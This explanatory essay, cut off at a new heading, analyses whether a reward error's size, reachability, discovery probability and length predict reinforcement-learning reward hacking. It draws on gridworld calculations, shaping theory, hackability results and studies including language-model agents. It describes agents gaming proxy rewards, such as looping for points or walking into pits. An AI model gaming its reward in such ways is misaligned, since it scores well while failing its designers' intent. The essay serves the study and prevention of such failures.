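# Whether the structure of a reward error predicts that a reinforcement learner will exploit it

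## What a reward error is and what it means to exploit one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act "through trial-and-error interactions with a dynamic environment" (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, *Reinforcement Learning*). The program receives a numerical score, the reward, for what follows its actions. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. People write the reward by hand or fit it to data, and it seldom matches what they want in every situation. A learner can then score well while failing to do what they intended. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

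A faulty reward does not always lead to exploitation. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately built nine faulty reward functions for tasks such as traffic control and insulin dosing, and trained agents on each. Performance on the real objective dropped in five of the nine. It would be useful to know in advance which faults a learner will exploit. The fault's own properties might help predict this: how much reward it gives, whether the learner can reach it, how likely the learner is to find it by chance, and how many steps it takes to use.

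### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model of the learner's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the learner (also called the agent) observes the current state, picks an action, collects the reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

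A policy, π, is a rule for acting: for every state it gives the probability of each action. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 counts for 10 if it comes immediately, 9.5 if it comes one step later, and about 6 if it comes ten steps later. The value of a policy, *J*(π), is its expected return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. A policy that is optimal under one reward function *R* may not be optimal under another.

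If the learner knew *T* and *R*, it could calculate the best policy. In the formulation of *Directed Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it knows neither and has to learn by acting, so it must explore, which means sometimes trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, takes a random action with probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. The optimal policy depends only on the MDP, but what the learner ends up doing also depends on which actions it happened to try. Most confusion about reward errors comes from treating the learner's behavior and the optimal policy as the same thing.

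### The error and its four properties

The true reward expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the one the learner trains on. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the designers of a recommender system care about users' well-being but reward watch time because well-being is hard to measure. A reward error is a difference between the proxy and the true reward at a given state and action. For language models, which receive one reward for a whole answer, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any difference between the two rewards for a given prompt and output.

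Skalse and colleagues write the value of a policy in a form that shows how an error gets into it. Let *F*^π(*s*, *a*) be the discounted number of times that policy π takes action *a* in state *s*. Then *J*(π) is the sum, over all states and actions, of *R*(*s*, *a*) × *F*^π(*s*, *a*). If the proxy overpays by δ(*s*, *a*), it follows that

*J*_proxy(π) − *J*_true(π) = Σ δ(*s*, *a*) × *F*^π(*s*, *a*).

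An error in the reward for a state inflates a policy's score by the size of the error times the number of times the policy visits that state, so a policy that never visits it gains nothing from the error. An exploit is behaviour that earns high proxy reward because of such an error but low true reward. A learner exploits the error when it settles on that behaviour.

This formula gives two of the four properties. Magnitude is how much proxy reward the error adds. Reachability is whether, and how often, any available policy can visit the states or produce the outputs where the error occurs. Someone with a complete model of the environment could calculate both before training starts.

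Discovery probability is the chance that the learner hits the exploit in one attempt, given its current policy and how it explores, so it also depends on the learner. If that chance stayed at one in a thousand, the learner would have about a 63% chance of hitting the exploit at least once in a thousand attempts. In practice the discovery probability changes during training because the policy changes, and the other rewards in the environment can move the policy towards the exploit or away from it.

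The last property, exploit length, is the number of correct steps the learner needs before the error pays. It works in two ways. Discounting makes a distant payoff worth less, and a long sequence is harder to hit by accident. A learner that picks at random among four moves gets one particular four-step sequence right once in 256 tries, and one particular eight-step sequence once in 65,536. (Where several routes lead to the same place the odds are better than this.)

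### A pit that pays

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a browser program for teaching, in which students train a learner on a five-by-five grid and can edit the rewards. The example is small enough to solve exactly. The learner starts in the top-left corner. The goal, in the opposite corner, is eight steps away and gives a reward of +10. Two pits, each four steps from the start, give −10, and both the goal and the pits end the episode. All other steps give −0.1, and γ is 0.95.

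The program uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state and action: the return to expect from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just observed:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where *s*′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions available there. News of a reward therefore travels backwards from the place where the learner found it, roughly one cell per visit. A reward the learner has never reached has no influence on the table at all.

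The shortest path to the goal has seven steps that cost 0.1 each and an eighth that pays 10. Its value is

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) + 10 × 0.95⁷ = −0.603 + 6.983 = 6.380.

Jueng gets the same 6.380 from value iteration, a standard method that computes the exact optimum when the whole MDP is known.

Now suppose that someone enters the wrong reward for the pits, *R* in place of −10. A pit takes three ordinary steps and a fourth that pays *R*, so walking into one is worth

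−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + *R* × 0.95³ = −0.285 + 0.857*R*.

Setting this equal to 6.380 gives *R* = 7.774, the threshold that Jueng found numerically. The best policy from the start leads to the goal when *R* is below this threshold and into a pit when *R* is above it. The correct value of *R* is −10, so the error has to reach nearly 18 points before the optimal policy changes. An error much larger than the reward for reaching the goal can therefore leave the optimal behaviour as the designer intended.

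Jueng trained the learner with the pit reward at +5, an error of 15 points, for 600 episodes with ε = 0.3. It ended up walking into a pit in 10 of 10 runs with different random seeds, even though that path is worth only about 4.0 under the reward as written, against 6.38 for the goal. Jueng reports that 100% of the training episodes ended in a pit as well. With the pit reward at +20, the learner again chose the pit in 10 of 10 runs, but this time the pit was the better choice under the reward it had. The pit path is worth 16.86, and value iteration picks it too.

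According to Jueng, the learner missed the better path at +5 because the pits are closer to the start than the goal is, and falling into one ends the episode, so the learner seldom gets the chance to find the goal. The layout supports this explanation, since a learner that moved entirely at random would reach the goal before falling into a pit in only about one episode in eighteen (a calculation from the grid, which Jueng does not give). Under the correct reward this does little harm, because each fall lowers the estimates for the moves that led to it and the learner starts to avoid the pits. Jueng's runs with the default rewards found the optimal path at every exploration rate tested. With the pit at +5, each fall raises those estimates, so the learner keeps returning to the pits.

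So the error caused the bad behaviour, although it didn't change the optimum. The result holds for 600 episodes at one exploration rate. Q-learning finds the optimum of any finite MDP if it explores without limit and its learning rate shrinks suitably, so a longer run or one with more exploration might well have escaped the bad behaviour.

### Two questions that look like one

Jueng calls the +5 run an exploration failure and reserves "reward hacking" for the +20 run, adding that the first reading of the +5 run was wrong about this. An exploration failure here means that the learner settles on behaviour that is not optimal even under the proxy, because it never found anything better.

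The vocabulary is not settled. Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance under the true reward, and they say that optimising need not mean reaching an optimum. The +5 run qualifies under their definition. A learner that wandered the grid forever would score −2 under both rewards, while one that walked into the pit would score +4.0 under the proxy and −8.9 under the true reward. Training that moves a learner from wandering to the pit therefore raises its proxy score and lowers its true score. It seems most useful to call the pit path an exploit in both runs and to ask separately why the learner takes it.

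The reason a learner exploits the error matters because the remedies differ. Exploring more thoroughly would lead the learner to the goal and stop the exploitation at +5, but at +20 it would only make the learner choose the pit more reliably. The trained learner behaves the same way in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart by watching it.

Whether the error makes the exploit optimal is therefore a separate question from whether the learner settles on it. In the +5 run, the learner settled on an exploit that was not optimal. A learner can also miss an exploit that is optimal. In a larger grid, a pit that pays 13 and lies twelve steps from the start would be worth slightly more than the goal, but a learner that found the goal first might never look for it. Jueng did not run such a case, but Shang and colleagues prove a similar result for an idealised language model trained by policy gradient,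 a family of methods that make above-average outputs more likely. They show that an error on outputs that are improbable enough at the start has a negligible effect over a limited stretch of training. More generally, Skalse and colleagues write that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Learners much larger than a table of 25 cells also settle on behaviour that earns less than the optimal policy under the reward they are trained on. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained neural networks to find an invisible path across a grid, where a step off the path sends the agent back. They added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. An agent that has learned the path never incurs the penalty, so the optimal policy stays the same. Without the penalty, the agents succeeded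 in 6% to 20% of test episodes, depending on the type of network. With the penalty, all six types had a success rate of zero across ten seeds each. The agents stayed on cells they had already found to be safe until time ran out.

A bonus for visiting new places reversed the damage for the five types of network with memory, and the two strongest went above 50%. One version of the bonus was only 0.3 times the penalty per step, yet it worked about as well as a version that was 2.6 times the penalty. The recovery is therefore hard to explain as one reward outweighing another. The agents had been failing because of what they had stopped trying. The harm also depended on the agents having somewhere to wait without penalty. In a second environment with no such place, a matched penalty caused no collapse.

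A language-model case is a less clear example. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grids. In one of them, Island Navigation, the reward contains no error, because it is the same as the measure of safe performance. The models still mostly learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode and avoids further step penalties. Only one run of the largest model came close to the maximum reward by reaching the goal. Çağatan and Zhao found that the models mistook water tiles for goal tiles, so part of the failure comes from misreading the map rather than from a lack of exploration.

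For this kind of failure, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends some simple checks before changing the algorithm. They are whether a random policy ever observes positive reward, whether a scripted expert can solve the task, and whether the reward arrives later than the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). In Jueng's grid that horizon is 20 steps and the goal is eight steps away, so delay does not explain the failure. The first check would mislead at a pit reward of +5, because a random policy observes positive reward but gets nearly all of it from the pit.

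### How length and repetition move the threshold

Jueng computed the threshold for pits four steps away. The same arithmetic works for any distance. If the pit is *k* steps from the start and everything else stays the same, it becomes optimal once its reward exceeds

12 × 0.95^(8 − *k*) − 2.

The figures below come from applying this formula to Jueng's settings. Only the four-step threshold appears in the paper, and the twelve-step pit would need a larger grid.

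| Steps to the pit | Pit reward at which the pit becomes optimal | Size of the error, from the correct −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 17.8 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 12 | 12.7 | 22.7 |

A longer exploit needs a larger error. Going from two steps to twelve raises the required error by about a third, or only from 9.4 to 10.4 with no discounting (γ = 1). The same change makes one particular sequence of moves about a million times less likely under random play. In this example, length affects whether the learner finds the exploit far more than it affects whether the exploit is optimal.

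The optimum depends much more on how often the learner can collect the mistaken reward. The pit gives its reward once and ends the episode. If the error instead applied to bumping into the edge of the grid, the learner could collect the reward from its first move and on every step after that. A reward of *b* on every step is worth *b*/(1 − 0.95), or 20*b*, so bumping forever beats walking to the goal when *b* exceeds 0.32, again by calculation from Jueng's settings. The correct reward for a bump is −0.1, so an error of 0.42 is enough, compared with nearly 18 for the pit.

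*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) reports a related result for reward functions that give a small reward for useful intermediate states as well as rewarding the final goal. Even slightly confusing the two can cause severe misalignment when the learner cannot visit high-reward states often but can keep returning to valuable states that give little reward themselves.

### Three views

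On the first view, exploitation depends on the error's size and reachability. If the error adds enough reward, often enough, to make an exploit the best policy under the proxy, a competent learner will eventually learn that exploit. On the second view, it depends on discovery. A learner reinforces only what it tries, so it can learn to exploit a modest error near its starting point, while a large error it never encounters does no harm. On the third view, it depends mainly on the learner's capability. The main evidence for this comes from Pan and colleagues, who found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones on the same faulty reward, in some cases with a sudden change of behaviour past a certain level of capability.

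## The view that size and reachability decide

A learner that keeps improving its proxy return will eventually abandon an exploit if another policy earns more, and otherwise keep it. On this view, a reward error therefore matters only if it changes which policy earns the most. Whether it does is independent of the algorithm, the random seed and the size of the network.

### When an exploit beats the intended behaviour

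Compare an exploit with the intended policy, meaning the one the designer had in mind. The proxy return of each is its true return plus the errors it collects, weighted by how often it visits the states where they occur. The exploit therefore has the higher proxy return exactly when

Σ δ(*s*, *a*) × [*F*^exploit(*s*, *a*) − *F*^intended(*s*, *a*)] > *J*_true(intended) − *J*_true(exploit).

The left side is how much more error the exploit collects than the intended policy does, and the right side is how much true return the exploit gives up. For the grid with the pits, this condition again gives a threshold of nearly 18 points.

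In the condition, δ is the size of the error, and *F* accounts for reachability because it is zero for any state the policy never visits. *F* is also larger when the policy collects the error repeatedly. A policy that visits the faulty state only once, at step *k*, collects the error with weight γ^*k*, while one that first visits at step *k* and then returns every *L* steps collects it with total weight γ^*k* / (1 − γ^*L*). The table shows how large an error must be to outweigh a true loss of 10 points if the exploit first reaches the faulty state after ten steps and the intended policy never goes there.

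| How often the exploit collects the error | Error needed, γ = 0.95 | Error needed, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Every fourth step | 3.1 | 0.44 |
| Every step | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The boat that circled for power-ups had found such a loop. When the learner discounts future reward only slightly, as at γ = 0.99, an error it can collect at every step adds about as much to its return as a single error a hundred times larger.

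Errors cancel out on steps that both policies take equally often. Rewarding the intended behaviour too little helps the exploit just as much as rewarding the exploit too much, so a designer who looks only for excessive rewards will miss part of the problem.

The condition also limits the damage. An exploit that wins under the proxy gives up less true return than the extra error it collects. If the reward is never wrong by more than ε at any state, that extra error can't exceed 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and errors of at most 0.1, the loss of true return stays below 4 points. Such a bound would make size a useful guide, but it has to hold at every state. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, considered assuming a bound on the error but decided against it because all of their examples violate it. In the boat race, for instance,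 the loop has a high observed reward and a true reward of zero.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a related upper bound on the worst gap between simulated and real return for learners that train in an imperfect simulator. The bound depends on how much reward an agent could collect if its reward were the simulator's error at each step. For reward errors, the formula above similarly implies that the policy the proxy overrates most is the optimal policy for the reward δ. A designer who suspects a particular error could therefore train an agent on that error alone and measure how much reward it collects.

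### Large errors that change nothing

A learner cannot exploit a reward error that no policy can reach, however large the error is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the existence of a state and action where the proxy reward far exceeds the true reward, so its definition includes errors in unreachable states. The paper measures a policy's misalignment by the average absolute error over the states the policy visits, which is closer to the condition above. But positive and negative errors don't cancel in this average, so it also counts errors that have no effect on the choice of policy.

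Engineers introduce such errors on purpose. When a goal is far away, they often add small rewards along the route to guide the learner, a practice known as reward shaping. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) show how this can go wrong. A bicycle loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 at the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point per round trip. Without discounting, repeating this forever is worth more than reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a similar case from practice, in which Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998 rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

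Subtracting 3 points for each step back solves the problem. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added any rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the general rule that, without discounting, the added rewards should sum to zero around every cycle.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, extended this to discounted rewards. Give every state a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and add to the reward for each move from *s* to *s*′ the bonus

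γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

A learner that passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on collects a total discounted bonus of

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The γΦ(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(*s*₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(*s*₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(*s*₂) in the third, and so on, leaving only γ^*n*Φ(*s*_*n*) − Φ(*s*₀) after *n* steps. The first term shrinks to zero as *n* grows, or is already zero if the episode has ended and final states have a potential of zero, so the total is −Φ(*s*₀) whatever the learner did in between. All policies start from the same state, so the bonus changes their returns by the same amount and preserves their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies.

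Φ can be arbitrarily large without changing the optimal policy. Suppose one ordinary cell of the five-by-five grid has a potential of 1,000 and all the others have zero. With γ = 0.95, the learner receives a bonus of 950 for entering that cell and loses 1,000 for leaving it. Discounted to the same moment, the two cancel. If the learner stays in the cell forever, it loses 50 per step, which has the same discounted total as the loss for leaving. The error in the reward is as large as a hundred times the value of the goal, but the optimal policy stays the same, whereas an error of 0.42 for bumping into the edge was enough to change it in the same grid.

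More errors become harmless once the environment is known. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines a wider class of reward changes that keep the same actions optimal. A new reward *R*′ belongs to the class if there is some function Ψ for which the expected value of *R*′ + γΨ(*s*′) equals Ψ(*s*) for every optimal action and is less than Ψ(*s*) for every other action. It can be less by any amount, so an error that makes a bad action look even worse leaves the optimal policy unchanged, however large the error is. For example, someone who typed −10,000 for the pits instead of −10 would get the same optimal policy.

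Language models can also have a harmless reward error, one that depends only on the prompt. A reward model could give every answer to cookery questions 50 extra points, and the best answer to each question would still be the same. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyse rewards that include an arbitrary term of this kind. They bound the regret, which is the true return that a policy loses compared with the best one, using the error that remains after subtracting each prompt's average error over its answers.

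### Small average errors that change a lot

People who fit a reward model to data can estimate its average error on that data. They seldom know its largest error, which may lie in outputs that nobody collected. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contains a bound that connects the two. If the average absolute error on the data is at most ε, then

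*J*_true(π) ≥ *J*_proxy(π) − ε × *C*(π).

*C*(π) is a coverage factor. It is large when the policy often gives answers that are rare in the data.

The coverage factor can make a large difference. Suppose a reward model is exact except for one kind of answer, which it overrates by 10 points and which makes up one in 10,000 answers in the data. Its average error is 0.001 points, which most people would consider very small. Before training, the policy gives this kind of answer as rarely as the data do, so its proxy return exceeds its true return by only 0.001 points. If training leads the policy to always give this kind of answer, the coverage factor is 10,000 and the gap grows to 10 points, the most the bound allows, although the reward model has not changed.

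*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training against a judge after correcting the judge with labels on selected outputs. The bound on regret there involves the variance of the remaining error on those outputs and a coverage factor. More labels reduce the variance, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large where the trained policy often goes and labelled outputs are scarce. The data also have to cover a range of policies between the one that training produces and the one that the correct reward would produce. For this reason the paper concentrates on choosing which outputs to label. (Because the bound uses the variance, an error that is the same for all outputs drops out here too.)

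This supports the view on reachability, which matters as much as the condition suggests because all of the danger comes from outputs that the policy can reach but the data hardly contain. It also makes the view harder to apply, since the designer knows least about the error on those outputs. A low average error is reassuring only about policies whose outputs resemble the data.

### Proxies that can never mislead

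If some errors are harmless, a designer might hope to build a proxy with only harmless errors, so that the learner's path no longer matters. In their work on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues asked when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that π has strictly higher return under one reward and π′ has strictly higher return under the other. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and no switch between policies in the set can raise the proxy return while reducing the true return.

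One of their examples is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean: attic, bedroom and kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it ignores the kitchen, it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. Hackability also depends on how much each room is worth. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, the robot can safely train on a reward of 1 for each room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy is no longer safe, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

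These robots either clean a room or don't. Skalse and colleagues proved that no safe proxies of this kind exist once policies can vary continuously, for example by cleaning the attic 30% or 31% of the time. If two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, either they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

A policy's return is a linear function of its visit counts, so each reward has one direction in which return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in behaviour raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. If the set of policies leaves room for small changes in every direction, it contains two policies that differ by this change, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Considering only policies that are close to optimal under the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic, doesn't prevent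 this, because these sets still leave that room.

With a finite set of policies there are gaps between them, and a useful unhackable proxy always exists unless the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this exception to the original theorem. In that case only two rankings are possible, one the reverse of the other, apart from a tie among all the policies. The same paper extends the theory to learners that plan in an imperfect model of their environment. It finds that even a finite set of policies offers no such guarantee for these learners, though a looser standard does hold if they plan over a short enough horizon.

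But hackability is far too broad to predict exploitation. Nearly every error makes a proxy hackable, even an error of a thousandth of a point, so hackability can't separate the five faulty rewards that led to a drop in performance in Pan and colleagues' experiments from the four that did not. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that a learner is very unlikely to come across. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring differences below some size and weighting pairs of policies by how likely they are to come up in training. The second suggestion would make the definition depend on the learner, which they had designed it not to do.

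*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the optimal policy under the current proxy and a trusted reference policy. The proxy is hackable only if one of them does better than the other on the proxy but worse on the true reward. If the reference policy stands in for the intended one, this is the condition from the start of the section. This version seems much more useful because it concerns the policy that training aims at rather than every possible pair.

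### How hard a learner can push on a proxy

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the property as a matter of degree rather than yes-or-no. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that training on a proxy will improve the true return at first and reduce it later.

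Karwowski and colleagues treat the visit counts of each policy as a point in space. The points for all policies fill a convex solid with flat faces, and each corner comes from a deterministic policy. A reward is a direction in this space. They measure the error by the angle between the true and proxy rewards, ignoring any part of either reward that no policy can influence. An angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Multiplying the proxy by a thousand doesn't change the angle, and neither does potential-based shaping, so this measure of size leaves out harmless errors.

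Training moves the policy through the solid roughly in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. In the interior, any angle below 90 degrees guarantees that the true return rises too. When the policy reaches a face, it can no longer move that way, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy return. This new direction may lower the true return.

An invented example shows how training can first raise the true return and then lower it. Let *y* be how often a policy does a useful task, up to a maximum of 1, and *x* how often it visits a faulty state, up to a maximum of 2. The true return is *y* − 0.3*x* and the proxy return is *y* + *x*. Training starts with *x* and *y* at zero and raises them equally until *y* reaches its maximum, which brings the true return from 0 to 0.7. After that only *x* can increase, and as it goes from 1 to 2 the proxy return rises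 from 2 to 3 while the true return falls to 0.4. The error was 1.3 per visit throughout, but the true return fell only once the policy could no longer do the useful task more often.

To see how common such a drop is, Karwowski and colleagues generated gridworlds, cliff walks, random environments of up to 512 states and tree-shaped environments. For each they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and built a series of proxies by blending in more and more of the other. They then optimised each proxy to different degrees. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Smaller angles made a drop less likely. The effect was milder for agents that discounted future reward more heavily, which fits the table above, since heavier discounting makes loops less valuable. The 19.3% figure isn't a reliable estimate of the rate in real training, because people don't make reward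 errors at random and the measure leaves out cases where the true return falls from the start.

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer is confident that the angle is at most θ. Training should stop at the first step where

(gain in proxy return) / (change in visit counts) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector).

The learner should stop when the proxy return rises too little per unit of change in behaviour. In the two-number example, the angle is about 62 degrees and the threshold is 1.25. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of change on the first stretch and 1 on the second, which is below the threshold, so training stops at the turn. If the designer had wrongly assumed an angle of at most 40 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.91 and training would have continued into the drop.

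In the experiments the rule prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss arises because the rule has to be safe for every true reward within the angle, including many that would have kept rising. If the true return in the example were *y* + 0.3*x* and the designer still allowed for 62 degrees, stopping at the turn would give 1.3 instead of the 1.6 available.

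*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a similar idea, with correlation in place of the angle. It trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. In five test environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case rewards than those from an earlier method, ORPO. Both approaches need someone to set a limit on how wrong the proxy is, and they lose their protection if that limit is too optimistic.

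### A learner that suspects its reward

Everitt and colleagues tested whether a learner could work out for itself where its reward is wrong. In their model, a corruption function turns each state's true reward into the reward the learner observes. Their example is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

Without assumptions about the corruption, a learner can do little to limit its worst-case regret. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. For every environment, they construct a mirror image in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes so that the learner observes the same rewards. The learner therefore behaves identically in both. Its true returns in the two add up to a fixed total, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other.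 The robot in the shower, for example, can't tell whether the reward for being there or the reward for baking cakes is corrupt.

They then made the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the learner can reach every state and stay there, and that states with high true reward are plentiful. Even then, two corrupt states are enough for near-maximal regret. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the learner can end up earning 0.01 per step when 1 is available. An agent that tries to infer the true reward from the observed one does no better, because it can't tell from its observations which states are corrupt. Like the example of the overrated answers, this counts against judging a reward by the share of states where it is wrong, since two errors in a hundred states can cause this much loss if one of them makes a poor state look like the best.

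Information about a state is more helpful when it comes from outside that state, as when a supervisor assesses the shower while the robot stands in the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues show that the learner can find the true reward in a finite time if it can observe every state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states, where *q* is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer. They also suggest having the learner randomise instead of always pursuing the highest observed reward, which may help when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

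### An ideal optimiser and an actual learner

None of these results accounts for how hard an exploit is to find. Skalse and colleagues ask whether a misleading pair of policies exists anywhere. Karwowski and colleagues compute their policies by value iteration, which uses complete knowledge of the environment. In the environment that Everitt and colleagues use for their proof about two corrupt states, the agent can move from any state to any other in a single step, so every exploit is one step away. The theory identifies what an ideal optimiser would exploit, but it is little help in predicting what a particular learner will do in the training time it has.

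A learner may exploit a reward error when the optimal policy would not, or fail to exploit one when the optimal policy would. In the five-by-five grid, the learner settled on a pit worth 5 points even though the condition implied that the goal was better. Real learners also miss behaviour that earns very high reward. Skalse and colleagues mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task that many researchers had studied before Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 that an agent could cartwheel and score so much more that it broke the simulator. An analysis of the optimum would have predicted some such behaviour before then, but the agents that people were training did not show it.

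Still, the condition predicts whether more exploration and longer training should eventually help, as with the pit at +5, or make the exploit more likely, as with the pit at +20. That prediction is useful before spending money on either, and it doesn't require forecasting when the learner will reach the best policy.

Even errors that provably leave the optimal policy unchanged can affect a learner during training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one without the bonus that starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. Giving the cell a potential of 1,000 is therefore equivalent to adding 1,000 points to the initial estimate for every move in that cell. With a learning rate of 0.1, each try removes about a tenth of the excess, so the learner needs roughly 44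 tries of each of the four moves to bring the estimates down to 10, and more if inflated estimates in the neighbouring cells keep them high. If training stops before then, the learner may still be returning to the cell even though the optimal policy does not favour it.

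## The view that the learner's chance of discovery decides

On this view, a reward error has no effect until the learner encounters it. Anyone predicting exploitation should therefore ask how likely the learner is to try the exploit before asking how much reward it yields.

### The wait under random play

Suppose an exploit requires one particular sequence of *k* moves, and the learner picks at random among four moves at each step. Its chance of getting the sequence right is (1/4)^*k*. If the chance of success in each episode is a constant *q*, the learner needs 1/*q* episodes on average to succeed for the first time, which is about 16.8 million for twelve moves. Making the exploit's reward a thousand times larger doesn't change this average, because the learner has not yet received the reward.

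*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) uses this reasoning to measure how hard it is to explore a task whose only reward is at the goal. Its separate measure of how hard it is to learn from experience after finding the goal is proportional to the length of the shortest solution. Doubling the length of an exploit therefore roughly doubles the difficulty of learning it once found, but squares the expected time to find it.

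Li and colleagues tested a weighted combination of the two measures on four tasks, including a sliding puzzle and a small Rubik's cube. Its correlation with the number of steps that four learning algorithms needed ranged from 0.40 to 0.95 and was mostly around 0.7 or higher. They chose the weights to maximise the correlation, so these figures are probably somewhat too high. Averaging 1/*q* over the starting states overestimated how long the learners took. They attribute this to learners often changing, after solving an easy state, in ways that help them solve harder ones. A learner may therefore find an exploit much sooner than the formula predicts if the exploit shares its first steps with some easier, rewarded behaviour.

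The wait also depends on what counts as one move. Nearly all of the 32 versions of each task let the learner choose certain fixed sequences of moves as single actions. If a learner with four moves gains a fifth action that performs four useful moves in a row, its chance of finding an eight-move exploit made of that sequence twice by random choice is 1 in 25 instead of 1 in 65,536.

Some algorithms explore far better than random play. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) compared three algorithms on a task called Deep Sea. The learner starts in the top-left corner of an *N* × *N* grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/*N*, and each move left gives 0. If the learner goes right at every step, it earns an extra point at the end. Random play achieves this with probability 2^−*N*,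 or about once in a thousand episodes for *N* = 10 and once in a million for *N* = 20. Until the learner finds the extra point, all the rewards it observes favour going left.

The grids ranged from *N* = 10 to *N* = 50. A2C and DQN, two standard algorithms that explore mostly by adding randomness to their actions, scored poorly. Only Bootstrapped DQN, designed for efficient exploration, performed well on the larger grids.

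The extra point in Deep Sea is the intended goal. If it were a mistake, going right would be an exploit worth 0.99, compared with 0 for the best alternative. An analysis of size and reachability would then predict exploitation on a grid of any size, but A2C and DQN would not find the exploit on a large grid. Switching to an algorithm that explores better would make exploitation more likely without changing the reward.

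### How policy gradient uses a reward

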